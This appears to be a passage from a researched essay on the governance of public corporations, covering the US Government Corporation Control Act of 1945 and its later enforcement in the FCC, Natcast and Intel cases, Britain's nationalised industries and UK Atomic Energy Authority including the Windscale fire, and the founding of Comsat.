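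Alternatives that relied on private ownership achieved less. The government offered contracts under which banks would finance plants and the military would repay the cost over five years, but these covered only $342 million of new facilities. Faster tax write-offs applied to $6.5 billion of facilities, though many were small.

The government did not need a corporation to own factories. By White's figures, it directly financed nearly $17 billion of industrial facilities, of which the DPC accounted for $9.2 billion, a little over half. The Army and Navy paid for much of the rest directly, and White notes that they adopted leases for some of their own plants, partly because the DPC's had worked well. The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that public investment did far more to win the war than business leaders later acknowledged. His argument supports government finance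 and ownership in general, including the military departments' own plants.

### The loan scandal of 1951

During the war, military agencies told the RFC which plants to finance. Afterward, its directors had to choose among private borrowers, who had good reason to seek political help. One of the largest was Lustron, a maker of prefabricated steel houses, which borrowed $37.5 million and failed in 1950.

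A Senate subcommittee under J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, investigated these loans. Its February 1951 report, *Favoritism and Influence*, found that the directors had yielded to outside pressure in approving some of the loans. It named Donald Dawson, the aide who handled appointments for President Harry Truman, among the people with influence over the board. The hearings also revealed that a lawyer whose firm represented RFC borrowers had bought a $9,540 mink coat for a White House stenographer. Her husband was a former RFC loan examiner who had gone to work for Lustron.

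Truman called the report "asinine", but he accepted its proposal to replace the five directors with a single administrator. The subcommittee wanted one person to be clearly responsible for each loan. Jones had in practice had that kind of control during the war, and Field found no evidence that he or anyone close to him had profited from his decisions. But his delays over aluminium and rubber had shown how much harm one overconfident person could do without being corrupt.

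Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, became the RFC's first administrator in May 1951 and tightened the rules on lending. Congress still voted in 1953 to end the RFC's lending and wind it up. A reorganisation plan reprinted in the U.S. Code (2005) abolished the RFC in 1957 and divided its remaining work among other agencies.

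## The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945

By 1945, the federal government had accumulated many corporations besides the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's wartime subsidiaries. *The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945* (Pritchett, 1946) cites a census that found about 115 federal corporate agencies with combined assets of more than $20 billion. That count exaggerates the number of distinct enterprises, because more than half of the agencies belonged to groups of similar lenders, such as the federal land banks.

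A joint committee of Congress spent two years studying government corporations. According to GAO (1998), the committee reported in 1944 that they had few financial controls and little supervision from Congress or the executive branch, and that many competed with private businesses. "There is no effective over-all control," it wrote. Agencies had also set up some corporations without asking Congress and chartered some under state law.

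In February 1945 Congress required GAO to audit every government corporation, and in December it replaced that rule with the broader Government Corporation Control Act. President Truman signed the Act on 6 December and said it would increase control over the corporations "without impairing their usefulness" (Truman Library, 1945).

### Budgets, audits and bank accounts

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 sorted government corporations into two lists. The wholly owned list included the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and Fannie Mae, which the government then owned. The much shorter mixed-ownership list included the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the federal land banks.

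Each wholly owned corporation had to submit a yearly "business-type" budget to the President's budget office by 15 September. This budget resembled a company's accounts and forecasts more than a department's request for money. It showed income, expenses, assets and debts, along with expected borrowing and any capital the corporation would return to the Treasury. The President could change the budget before sending it to Congress.

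The budget gave Congress information, but the corporation did not have to wait for Congress to approve it. If Congress did nothing, the corporation could carry on under its existing powers, pay for its work as before, and sign contracts lasting several years. But the budget director, with the President's approval, could recommend treating a corporation as an ordinary agency in all financial matters. If Congress agreed, the corporation would keep its separate legal identity but lose its financial independence.

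GAO had to audit each corporation by commercial standards, which meant checking whether the accounts gave a true picture of the business. GAO worked at the corporation's offices, with access to all its records, and reported to Congress by 15 January. The report had to list any transaction that GAO thought unlawful. The corporation paid for the audit and generally could not spend its funds on a private one.

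The Act gave the Treasury control over the corporations' banking. They had to keep their money with the Treasury or, with its approval, in a Federal Reserve bank or another approved bank. Temporary accounts of up to $50,000 were exempt. The Treasury also had to approve the interest rate, maturity, price and timing of any bonds they sold to the public. The Act set no limit on how much a corporation could borrow, so any limit had to come from its charter or another law.

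Mixed-ownership corporations did not have to submit budgets. GAO audited them only for periods when they held government capital, and the Treasury's controls lapsed once they had repaid that capital. Several farm lenders, including some on the wholly owned list, only had to consult the Treasury before selling bonds. If the Treasury and a lender could not agree, the Treasury could complain to the President and Congress but could not block the sale.

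Congress put the TVA on the Act's list of wholly owned corporations but let it keep two existing freedoms. The TVA could still use its electricity revenue to run the power system before paying the rest to the Treasury. A 1941 law also continued to limit the GAO's power to disallow spending that the TVA's board considered necessary.

### What the Act changed and what it missed

Existing corporations could no longer choose their own bank and auditor or sell bonds whenever they liked, but they kept most of their other flexibility. The executive branch lost more, because it now needed specific authority from Congress to create any new corporation like the wartime subsidiaries.

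The Congressional Research Service notes that the financial controls still apply only to corporations named in the law. They do not cover the Postal Service, or Fannie Mae since it became a shareholder-owned company. Congress can therefore exempt a new corporation by not naming it in the law.

The Act also does not specify who appoints or dismisses directors. Froomkin criticised the narrow audits the Act required, which included financial statements and a list of unlawful transactions but no measure of results. In 1990 Congress moved the main responsibility for these audits from GAO to the corporations' inspectors general.

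### Only Congress can create a corporation

The Act's most far-reaching rule, now section 9102 of Title 31, is that an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only under a law that specifically authorises it (U.S. Code, *Establishing and acquiring corporations*, 2020). The 1945 wording also explicitly covered officials and government corporations, so a corporation could not create subsidiaries on its own authority. Unlike the Act's financial controls, the rule does not depend on a list of corporations.

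Congress also gave wholly owned corporations with state or local charters until 30 June 1948 to obtain a federal charter or close. The Commodity Credit Corporation, which supports farm prices, had held a Delaware charter since 1933. Congress gave it a federal one on 29 June 1948.

The best-known breach of the rule came in July 1997, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered an association of local telephone companies to form two non-profit corporations in Delaware. Congress had extended telephone subsidies to schools, libraries and rural health care providers in 1996, but had not said how the FCC should run the new programmes. One of the corporations, the Schools and Libraries Corporation, ran a programme worth up to $2.25 billion a year, according to Nextgov's *FCC backpedals on E-Rate management* (1998).

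Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska asked GAO whether the FCC had the authority to establish the corporations. The FCC argued that the telephone association, not the FCC, had established them. It also relied on a 1934 law allowing it to "perform any and all acts" necessary for its functions.

GAO rejected both arguments. The general power in the 1934 law could not override a later Act that required specific authority, and an agency could not avoid the rule by having someone else file the incorporation papers. The FCC's chairman chose or approved the directors, and had to approve their dismissal and the choice of chief executive. One of the corporations had described itself as "created by the Federal Communications Commission". GAO also noted that in the same 1996 law Congress had expressly let the FCC create bodies to manage telephone numbers, but had given it no such power for these subsidies.

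Because the corporations were private, federal rules on hiring, purchasing, ethics and disclosure did not apply to them, and they did not send their budgets to Congress. The joint committee had found much the same weaknesses in 1944.

GAO could report the violation but could not close the corporations, and the Act sets no penalty for breaking the rule. The FCC proposed moving both programmes to the Universal Service Administrative Company, which the telephone association had also formed under the same FCC order. The FCC had dealt with the two corporations GAO objected to, but it had not brought the schools programme under ordinary federal controls. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2005) found that a private non-profit corporation still ran the programme without a contract and that the money stayed outside the Treasury.

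### The closure of Natcast

The rule had a much larger effect in 2025, when the executive branch enforced it against one of its own projects. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises the American semiconductor industry, required the Commerce Department to establish a national research centre. Commerce awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new non-profit company, to operate the centre. Midpage's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act*, a summary on a legal research site, describes how Commerce set up a committee to find Natcast's first board members and paid for a 249-page guidebook that included model bylaws.

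The Justice Department (2025) concluded in an opinion that Commerce had exercised "undue control" over the private individuals who incorporated Natcast and had therefore broken the Act. GAO had reasoned the same way about the FCC, but this time the agency acted on the finding. Commerce had already cancelled the award in August 2025, after consulting the Justice Department. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month.

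Because of the change, Commerce lost at least two years of planning and could not recover $64.1 million, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce now plans to run the centre itself. Its officials told GAO they had changed course to fit the new administration's priorities, so the legal problem was probably not the only reason for closing Natcast. No court has ruled on whether Natcast's creation was lawful.

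### The government's stake in Intel

In the same month that Commerce cancelled Natcast's award, it acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for agreeing to release $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded. About $5.7 billion came from the main CHIPS Act programme and $3.2 billion from a project to make chips for defence and intelligence. By 15 July 2026 the shares were worth about $44.6 billion, according to GAO. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* counts about 30 deals that the administration has made for stakes in companies.

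Section 9102 probably does not prohibit the Intel deal. It would apply only if Commerce had "acquired" Intel and Intel was acting as an agency. A 9.9 percent stake does not give Commerce control, and *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney 2025) notes that Commerce must support the board's nominees and proposals, with minor exceptions. Intel also sells its own products, whereas the FCC's corporations existed only to run federal programmes.

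An earlier Justice Department opinion gives this reading some support. *Applicability of Government Corporation Control Act to "Gain Sharing Benefit" Agreement* (2000) concluded that NASA did not need approval from Congress for an agreement under which a private company would pay it cash if the company's share price rose. A financial interest in a company's success is therefore not enough to trigger the rule. But NASA received no shares, so the opinion does not settle the Intel question.

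An argument that section 9102 applies would have to rest on informal control, since GAO and the Justice Department both looked beyond the formal documents in the FCC and Natcast cases. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a Commerce lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". This is good evidence that the government pressed Intel to accept the deal, but it does not show that Intel now carries out government work on Commerce's instructions.

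Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has challenged the deal on the broader ground that a federal agency may do only what Congress has authorised. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law allows Commerce to take shares in Intel, and asks the court to cancel them. The law governing the semiconductor programme lets Commerce provide direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. Congress has given a few other agencies, including the International Development Finance Corporation, power to buy shares, and Tierney points out that it also explicitly authorised the 2008 bank rescue. Congress would have had little need for such laws if the power to make grants already included the power to demand shares.

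Commerce responds that its discretion over grants lets it attach conditions, including a transfer of shares. The lawyer Peter Harrell, whom Tierney quotes, thinks the government has "colorable", or plausible, authority to take stakes in companies far more often than it has before. Tierney disagrees in Intel's case, partly because Congress did not adopt Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren's amendment to the CHIPS Act, which would have required equity stakes. This is weak evidence, since Congress may have declined to require such stakes without wanting to forbid them. Intel warned investors that a court or another branch of government might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

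Paisner also argues that Intel gave away its shares for money it was already owed or had a right to receive. This is only partly convincing. By June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its main grant and had earned another $850 million that Commerce had not yet paid, but most of the rest depended on Intel meeting future construction and production targets. Commerce dropped those targets as part of the deal and treated the projects as complete, so Intel did gain something for its shares. The government gave up its means of making Intel finish the factories.

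Intel's directors deny that they simply gave in. Their lawyers say the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The board's minutes give some support to both sides. They record that the directors found the original terms unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

Paisner sued in a Delaware state court on 5 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). The case moved to federal court in April, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists motions to dismiss from both Intel and Commerce in May. Judge Richard Andrews has not yet ruled, and Stan reports that the court will hold a hearing on 10 December 2026. Congress could also settle the matter by legislation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it was considering a change in 2026 to the Defense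 Production Act, a law on supplies needed for national defence, that would expressly allow the President to take stakes in companies.

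## British public corporations and the UK Atomic Energy Authority

While Congress was putting American government corporations under common rules on budgets and audits, Britain's Labour government was using public corporations to take over whole industries. Between 1946 and 1949 Parliament passed Acts nationalising the Bank of England, coal, the airlines, the railways, electricity, gas and steel. Ministers had most of the control over the new corporations. They appointed the boards, could veto large investments and answered questions in Parliament. In 1954 Parliament created a version of the public corporation, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, to run the country's nuclear weapons and reactor programmes.

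### Herbert Morrison's public board

The public corporation owed most to Herbert Morrison, Labour's Minister of Transport from 1929 to 1931, who drafted a bill to merge London's competing buses, trams and underground railways. In *Socialisation and Transport* (1933), he explained why he did not want a government department to run them. He argued that Members of Parliament for steel towns would demand cheap freight for steel, and election candidates would outbid each other with promises to transport workers. The Treasury would hold managers' pay close to civil-service salaries. Ministers busy running industries would also have no time to nationalise more.

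Morrison proposed a board whose members had shown ability in transport, business, finance or public affairs. The minister would appoint them for fixed terms and could remove them for inability or misbehaviour. MPs could not serve. Morrison rejected a board of delegates from trade unions, councils and other interests. He was also doubtful about a full-time board of technical experts, because each expert would defend his own department and avoid criticising the others.

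Later British law let ministers give boards general directions, but Morrison's original scheme did not. He wrote that, apart from a few duties fixed by law, the minister would have "no right to interfere with the work of the Board". The main duty was to decide appeals from local authorities that wanted better services. Morrison thought that a bad minister with wider powers could easily ruin the business, and that weak managers would use the minister as an excuse for their failures.

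Morrison still expected the minister to have influence. Before a delicate decision, the chairman might talk to the minister unofficially to learn his views. The minister would have to answer questions about the board in Parliament, and could warn the chairman that he would not defend an unpopular policy as his own. Morrison saw no danger in these conversations, since "No self-respecting Board would tolerate political interference".

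The coalition government that took over Morrison's bill transferred the power to choose the board from the minister to five trustees, including the chairman of the London County Council and the heads of the accountants' and solicitors' professional bodies. Morrison objected that each trustee could blame the others for a bad appointment and that questions in Parliament would be useless. The London Passenger Transport Board started work in July 1933, according to the Fabian Society's *On the right track*.

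### Directions that ministers seldom gave

The post-war Acts returned the power to appoint board members to ministers and let them give boards general directions in the national interest. *Ministerial Control of the British Nationalized Industries* (1951) calls the resulting bodies "public corporations, strong minister type". Nationalisation had removed the shareholders, and the Labour government reasoned that only a minister answerable to Parliament could exercise the owner's rights for the public.

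Ministers hardly used the new power. In February 1952 Geoffrey Lloyd, the Minister of Fuel and Power, told the Commons that neither he nor any of his predecessors had issued a general direction to the coal, electricity or gas boards (Hansard, 1952). Tutton (2019), in *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK*, finds that formal directions remained rare throughout the period of public ownership, while ministers constantly intervened informally.

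Tutton's explanation for this is that a minister had to answer to Parliament for a formal direction but could keep a private request hidden. A direction that cost a board money also raised the question of whether the government should compensate it, which Morrison opposed. According to Roy's *State holding companies* (1974), ministers also had informal control over investment, purchasing, prices and staffing, which they exercised mainly through finance. The formal power was still useful as a threat. The 1951 article cites a report that one corporation complied with a request only after the minister made clear that he would otherwise issue a direction.

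In 1957, during a crisis for the pound, the Chancellor got all the nationalised industries to freeze their prices just by asking. This is better evidence that the electricity industry had lost its autonomy than the Act passed that year, which let the minister give general directions to the new Electricity Council. Woodhouse (2026) argues in *Power Failure* that the Act had taken away the industry's autonomy before the freeze, but the minister already had powers of direction under the Electricity Act 1947, which appears in a list of such laws in Hansard (1976).

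Complaints about ministerial interference grew in the 1960s. Sir Richard Nugent, a Conservative who had chaired the Commons committee on the nationalised industries, protested that ministers were interfering with gas prices, according to Hansard's *Nationalised Industries (General)*. Some chairmen resisted it. A member of Parliament quoted the head of the National Coal Board as saying he was responsible to the nation, not to individual ministers, who came and went (Hansard (1968)).

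In 1968 the Select Committee on Nationalised Industries published a study of ministerial control. It concluded that Parliament had wanted ministers to set broad policy and leave management to the boards, but that ministers had given the boards little clear guidance and involved themselves in the details of investment, prices and pay. The committee recommended that ministers state their policies openly and that a single new ministry oversee the efficiency of all the boards.

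It also recommended a legal power to control fuel prices. In April 1969 Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative, asked the Minister of Power whether he would stop trying to control prices if he did not take that power (Hansard (1969)). The Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, had already rejected a minister for the nationalised industries in 1965, calling an earlier Conservative experiment "an unmitigated disaster" (Hansard (1965)). His government turned down the proposed ministry in 1969.

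The boards performed well despite informal control. Roy, who wanted a different kind of state company, thought they had done surprisingly well, and pointed to falling relative prices for gas and electricity until the early 1970s. Informal control harmed accountability more than performance, because customers and Parliament often could not tell whether a board or the minister had decided to hold down prices.

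### Dismissing a British board member

The best-known early dismissals were at the Overseas Food Corporation, which was running a disastrous scheme to grow groundnuts in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania. John Strachey, the Minister of Food, forced one director to resign and dismissed another who refused. The 1951 article calls the evidence that these two were especially to blame "unconvincing" and warns that such dismissals could damage the standing of public boards.

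Strachey's critics attacked his judgement, but the case raised no constitutional question like the one in Arthur Morgan's lawsuit against the Tennessee Valley Authority. A British court can decide whether a minister has followed an Act of Parliament, but it cannot strike the Act down. Parliament can therefore let a minister dismiss members of any public board at will or only for misbehaviour. The protection in Morrison's bill would have been valid for a transport company, a regulator or a weapons laboratory.

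A British board is not necessarily safer from ministers, however. A government with a Commons majority can usually change the rules by passing another Act, and a minister can wait for an uncooperative member's term to end, which may take only three years.

### Moving atomic energy out of the Ministry of Supply

Britain's post-war atomic project developed within the Ministry of Supply, the department that obtained weapons for the armed forces. John Cockcroft ran the research centre at Harwell, Christopher Hinton built and ran the factories and reactors, and William Penney designed the bomb, which Britain first tested in October 1952. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that the civil service was the wrong place for a large industrial project. Its pay scales made it hard to keep engineers, and its approval procedures were slow. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply,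 opposed moving the project out of the ministry but lost.

The *Atomic Energy Authority Act 1954* created the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a chairman and seven to ten other members. Three members had to have experience of atomic energy, one of administration and finance, and one of organising workers. According to a historical column in the Macau Daily Times, Edwin Plowden, a former Treasury planner, became chairman, and Cockcroft, Hinton and Penney joined the board. The three experts continued to run their own parts of the project, so the board was close to the kind Morrison had warned against, in which heads of departments judge each other's work.

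The Authority could research, produce and sell atomic energy, make radioactive materials, and build whatever it needed for this work. It could produce weapons only by arrangement with the Minister of Supply, but it could experiment with improved designs on its own initiative. Its staff were no longer civil servants. For most purposes the law did not treat the Authority as part of the Crown, so people could sue it much as they could sue a company.

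The Atomic Energy Authority had much less freedom over money. Parliament voted its funds, and the responsible minister, with the Treasury's consent, decided how much to pay it. He could also decide how it used its own earnings or take them for the Exchequer. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament, examined the accounts every year. The Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, has not needed appropriations for its power stations since 1959.

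The minister's power to give directions was also broader than the power Morrison's followers had given ministers over the coal or gas boards. His directions could be "general or particular", so he could order the Authority to take a specific action. He had to consult it first, and under the Act he was not to intervene in detail "unless in his opinion overriding national interests so require". The Act set no grounds for dismissing members, who held office on the terms the minister had set when appointing them.

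The first minister responsible for the Authority was the Lord President of the Council, a senior member of the cabinet. Lord Salisbury, who held that post, sat in the House of Lords, so other ministers had to speak for the Authority in the Commons. Responsibility passed to the Prime Minister in 1957 and then moved between several departments. Notes to a later text of the Act list five transfer orders between 1957 and 1970.

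The committee that studied the nationalised industries could not examine the Authority under its normal terms of reference. Hansard's *Nationalised Industries (Select Committee)* records that these covered only corporations that did not get most of their income from Parliament. The Authority depended on Parliament's money, so members could question its spending every year, but secrecy limited what they could learn. The minister could remove from its annual report anything he thought would harm national security.

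The Act required the Authority to ensure that radiation from its sites harmed nobody. Two other ministers had to approve its discharges of radioactive waste and could send inspectors to take samples. But the Act did not require the Authority to get outside approval for the design or operation of its reactors.

### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for bombs. Hinton's organisation had built them for the Ministry of Supply, and the Authority took over the piles along with most of the people who understood them. Each pile was a huge block of graphite containing uranium fuel. To cool it, fans blew air through the block and up a tall chimney.

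Neutrons from the fuel knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place. The displaced atoms store energy, which can escape suddenly as heat, so the operators released it from time to time by warming the graphite. They began one of these releases in Pile 1 on 7 October 1957. The next morning they thought the release was dying away too soon and heated the pile again. The designers had positioned the temperature gauges for normal operation, and the gauges missed the hottest places.

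By 10 October the fuel was on fire, and carbon dioxide failed to put it out. The next day the staff pumped in water, knowing this might cause an explosion, and then shut off the air. Filters that Cockcroft had insisted on adding to the chimneys caught some of the radioactive material, but enough escaped for the government to ban the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later studies estimated that the fire may have caused 100 to 240 cancers.

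Plowden, the Authority's chairman, asked Penney to lead an inquiry into the fire. Penney sat on the Authority's board, and the weapons programme he ran depended on material from the piles. The inquiry's other members were the deputy director of Harwell and two university professors of engineering. Few people outside the Authority knew enough to investigate the fire, and many of those who did had worked on the project.

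Penney's team finished in less than two weeks, and his conflict of interest does not seem to have softened its report. The team found that the operators had caused the fire by applying the second heating too soon and too quickly, but that they had inadequate instruments and no proper manual for the procedure. It also found that the Authority had too few technical staff and had divided responsibility for the piles unclearly.

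### What Macmillan withheld

Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister, had become the minister responsible for the Authority earlier that year. He refused to publish Penney's report and had the printed copies recalled. In November the government published a White Paper with a shorter account of the causes, including the operators' errors and the poor instruments. It explained the immediate cause of the fire to the public but left out much of the evidence, and some Windscale staff felt that it blamed them for their superiors' failures.

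Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, which required Congress to change the law. He feared that Penney's full report would make the British look incompetent. He wrote in his diary that a company's board might expect to receive such a report, but that publishing it to the world, and especially to the Americans, was a different matter. Congress changed the law in 1958, and the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear weapons that July. The government released the full report in January 1988.

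A department would probably have kept the report secret too, so the secrecy was not due to the corporate form. But the corporate form gave Parliament no extra protection against such secrecy. Members relied on the responsible minister to tell them what had gone wrong at the Authority, and in 1957 that minister had a strong diplomatic reason to protect its reputation.

### Licensing everyone except the Authority

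Macmillan also asked Sir Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead a committee on the Authority's organisation. The committee recommended a stronger safety branch inside the Authority. Parliament then passed a licensing law in 1959, and the Ministry of Power set up an inspectorate to enforce it. This gave Britain a nuclear regulator separate from the Authority while the electricity boards were building their first reactors.

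The new law did not apply to the Authority's own reactors, and Parliament kept the exemption when it replaced the law in 1965. Under the section *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, "no person other than the Authority" may operate a reactor on an unlicensed site. The exemption made some practical sense in 1959, because the Authority employed most of the country's reactor experts and its weapons work was secret. A new inspectorate would have had to recruit from the Authority to find people capable of judging it. This reason weakened as the inspectorate gained experience.

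The main Windscale factory needed a licence from 1971, when the Authority handed it to a new company. The sites the Authority kept did not need licences until 1990, 33 years after the Windscale fire. The nuclear weapons factories have needed them since 1997.

### The Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor

The Authority also advised the government on which reactors the country should build, while designing reactors of its own. Its candidate for the second generation of British nuclear power stations was the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), which uses graphite and carbon dioxide and runs at a higher temperature than the first-generation reactors. American companies were offering reactors cooled by ordinary water.

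The customer was another public corporation, the Central Electricity Generating Board. Hinton had left the Authority to become the Board's first chairman, and he pressed for foreign designs to be considered seriously. In 1965, after he retired, the Board compared bids for a station at Dungeness, on the Kent coast, and chose an AGR over an American boiling-water reactor. Fred Lee, the Minister of Power, told the Commons that Britain had hit the jackpot.

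The comparison depended on untested assumptions. The Authority's only AGR, at Windscale, produced about 30 megawatts, while each of the two reactors at Dungeness B was to produce about 600. Part of the AGR's expected advantage came from refuelling it without shutting it down, which was never routine at Dungeness B. The winning builder, Atomic Power Constructions, had prepared its design hurriedly and collapsed in 1969 with the station far from finished.

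The Board had expected electricity from Dungeness B in 1970 but did not get any until 1983. The station cost several times the original estimate after allowing for inflation. It was often out of service, produced its last electricity in 2018 and officially closed in 2021. American utilities also had large overruns, but they ordered from several competing manufacturers. Britain, by contrast, had committed itself to one type of reactor by ordering four more AGR stations before the first one worked.

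The Authority was the government's chief adviser on reactors, but it had spent years developing one of the candidates, and ministers had no equally experienced adviser without a stake in the result. The Generating Board and ministers shared the blame, since the Board had its own engineers and made the choice, and ministers wanted a British design to win. The AGR was not a failure everywhere, as the station at Hinkley Point in Somerset ran from 1976 to 2022.

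### The break-up and the return to research

The Authority gave up its factories on 1 April 1971, the date fixed by HMSO's *The Atomic Energy Authority Act 1971 (Appointed Day) Order 1971*. British Nuclear Fuels took over the production and reprocessing of nuclear fuel, including the main works at Windscale. The Radiochemical Centre took over the production of radioactive materials for medicine and industry. The Authority initially held the shares in both companies. Both businesses already had paying customers, and the government wanted them to operate more commercially than a body funded by Parliament could.

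The *Atomic Energy Authority (Weapons Group) Act 1973* transferred the Authority's bomb designers to the Secretary of State, and they became part of the Ministry of Defence. Parliament had moved this work out of a government department less than 20 years earlier to give it more freedom.

The Authority kept its research laboratories. Since 1965, Parliament had allowed it to do research unrelated to atomic energy when the minister required it, and Harwell sold more of its expertise to industry as reactor work declined. In 1996 the government sold most of this commercial business as AEA Technology. A separate public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, became responsible for cleaning up the old reactor sites in 2005.

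Today the Authority mainly develops fusion, which would produce energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. It runs the national fusion programme at Culham in Oxfordshire, according to Energy Live News' *BEIS appoints new UK Atomic Energy Authority board members* (2018). It operated the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment, there until December 2023. It is also leading plans for a prototype fusion power station on the site of a former coal plant at West Burton in Nottinghamshire.

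Ministers still control the board in much the same way as in 1954. The Secretary of State appoints the members, often for three years, as with those announced in the UK Government's *New appointees to UK Atomic Energy Authority*. The Act now allows between four and fifteen members besides the chairman, and they still leave office according to the terms of their appointment.

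## Comsat, a private company chartered for a public purpose

In 1962 Congress gave the government far less control over satellite communications than Parliament had given ministers over atomic energy. Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Private investors supplied all the capital and elected twelve of the fifteen directors, and the President appointed the other three.

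### The choice of 1962

In 1962, telephone calls across the Atlantic travelled mostly by undersea cable, and the cables could carry only about 200 calls at once. Engineers expected a single satellite in high orbit to carry more than 1,000. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which had a near-monopoly on overseas calls from the United States, launched its own experimental satellite, Telstar, in July of that year.

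AT&T wanted the international telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, to own the satellites. Smaller carriers feared that AT&T would dominate the group, and independent manufacturers feared that carriers would buy equipment from their own subsidiaries.

Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma led the supporters of private ownership. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee proposed a government corporation that would build the satellites and ground stations and rent out channels, much as the TVA sold power. Under another proposal, NASA would have set up the satellites, and private contractors would have operated them for a fee.

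*Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) explains why Congress rejected the alternatives to Comsat. One satellite system would have far more capacity than anyone needed, so Congress did not expect a competitor to appear soon. A company owned only by carriers could have shut out rivals and suppliers. Government ownership went against the American tradition of private telephone service. Congress could have waited until the market supported several systems, but it wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

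Kefauver, Wayne Morse, Russell Long and other liberal Democrats in the Senate called the bill a giveaway to AT&T because taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research. They talked for days to prevent a vote. On 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time it had cut off a filibuster since 1927. It passed the bill three days later, 66 to 11.

The critics who called Comsat a giveaway were partly right. Leonard Marks, one of its first directors, told the COMSAT History Project that the government had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the technology and handed it over "without any cost". Comsat had to pay NASA to launch its satellites, but the government received no shares for its earlier research.

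The presidential directors were part of the compromise that got the bill through. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division recalled suggesting them to his colleague Nicholas Katzenbach, who was negotiating with the Senate. Loevinger thought the idea did as much as anything to break the deadlock, though he warned that his memory of the period was vague.

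### What the Communications Satellite Act required

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* provided for a company that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". District of Columbia company law applied to it except where that law conflicted with the Act. Congress kept the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time.

The Act reserved half the shares for carriers approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). No other shareholder could own more than 10 percent. The carriers elected six directors each year, and the other shareholders elected another six. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, but Schrader (1965) pointed out in *The Communications Satellite Corporation* that two large carriers could still fill all six carrier seats.

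The President appointed three directors for staggered three-year terms, with the Senate's consent. The Act had no provision for dismissing them. In October 1962 Attorney General Robert Kennedy concluded that the directors were not officers of the United States. The Supreme Court had based the President's removal power on his control of executive officers, so it was doubtful whether he could dismiss a Comsat director before the term ended, though he could replace one afterwards.

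The Act divided supervision of Comsat among several parts of the government. The President was to coordinate the agencies involved, supervise Comsat's relations with foreign governments and report to Congress every year. NASA gave technical advice and launched the satellites. Comsat had to tell the State Department about any business negotiations abroad, but the department could only advise. Schrader thought the State Department should have conducted these negotiations itself, partly because the Act left Comsat to decide which discussions counted as business negotiations.

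The FCC had the most detailed powers. It regulated Comsat's prices, licensed ground stations and had to ensure that Comsat bought equipment competitively. After the first share issue, Comsat needed the FCC's permission to sell more stock or borrow money. In the summer of 1963 the FCC criticised the directors for not yet offering shares to the public. It approved a bank loan of $600,000 but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. Comsat complained that the FCC was taking over the directors' job.

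Schrader doubted that a company under such close supervision was really private, but the Supreme Court's later decision on Amtrak suggests that Comsat was. The Court treated Amtrak as part of the government largely because the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors, whereas the President chose only a fifth of Comsat's.

### The share sale and AT&T's exit

President Kennedy appointed Comsat's founding directors, called incorporators, and made Philip Graham, the publisher of the *Washington Post*, their temporary chairman. David Melamed, Comsat's first corporate secretary, told the COMSAT History Project that the incorporators had to find out whether a commercial satellite system was practical before they could sell shares in one.

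In June 1964 Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 each, raising $200 million. The carriers bought half. AT&T took about 29 percent of the company, and ITT, another telephone company, took about 10 percent. AT&T elected three of the six carrier directors on the board and ITT elected two. The last seat went to an executive of the Hawaiian Telephone Company.

Comsat's largest shareholders were therefore also its main customers and, as owners of the undersea cables, its competitors. The Act made this conflict worse. Regulators let a carrier charge its customers enough to earn a profit on its investment in cables, but the Act barred carriers from counting their voting shares in Comsat toward that investment. A carrier could pass on the cost of renting a satellite channel but earned no comparable return on it, so it had a reason to prefer its own cables.

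Ted Westfall, a board member, told the COMSAT History Project that there was "no question" that the carrier directors had a conflict of interest. The board set up a committee to check that contracts with AT&T and other affiliated companies were fair to Comsat. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's president, told the project that the carrier directors abstained when the board discussed how to enter the domestic satellite business.

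AT&T's involvement also helped Comsat. European telephone systems belonged to governments, which were unsure whether to deal with an unknown American company. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Comsat's corporate secretary said that AT&T had gone to Europe to persuade those governments that the project was serious.

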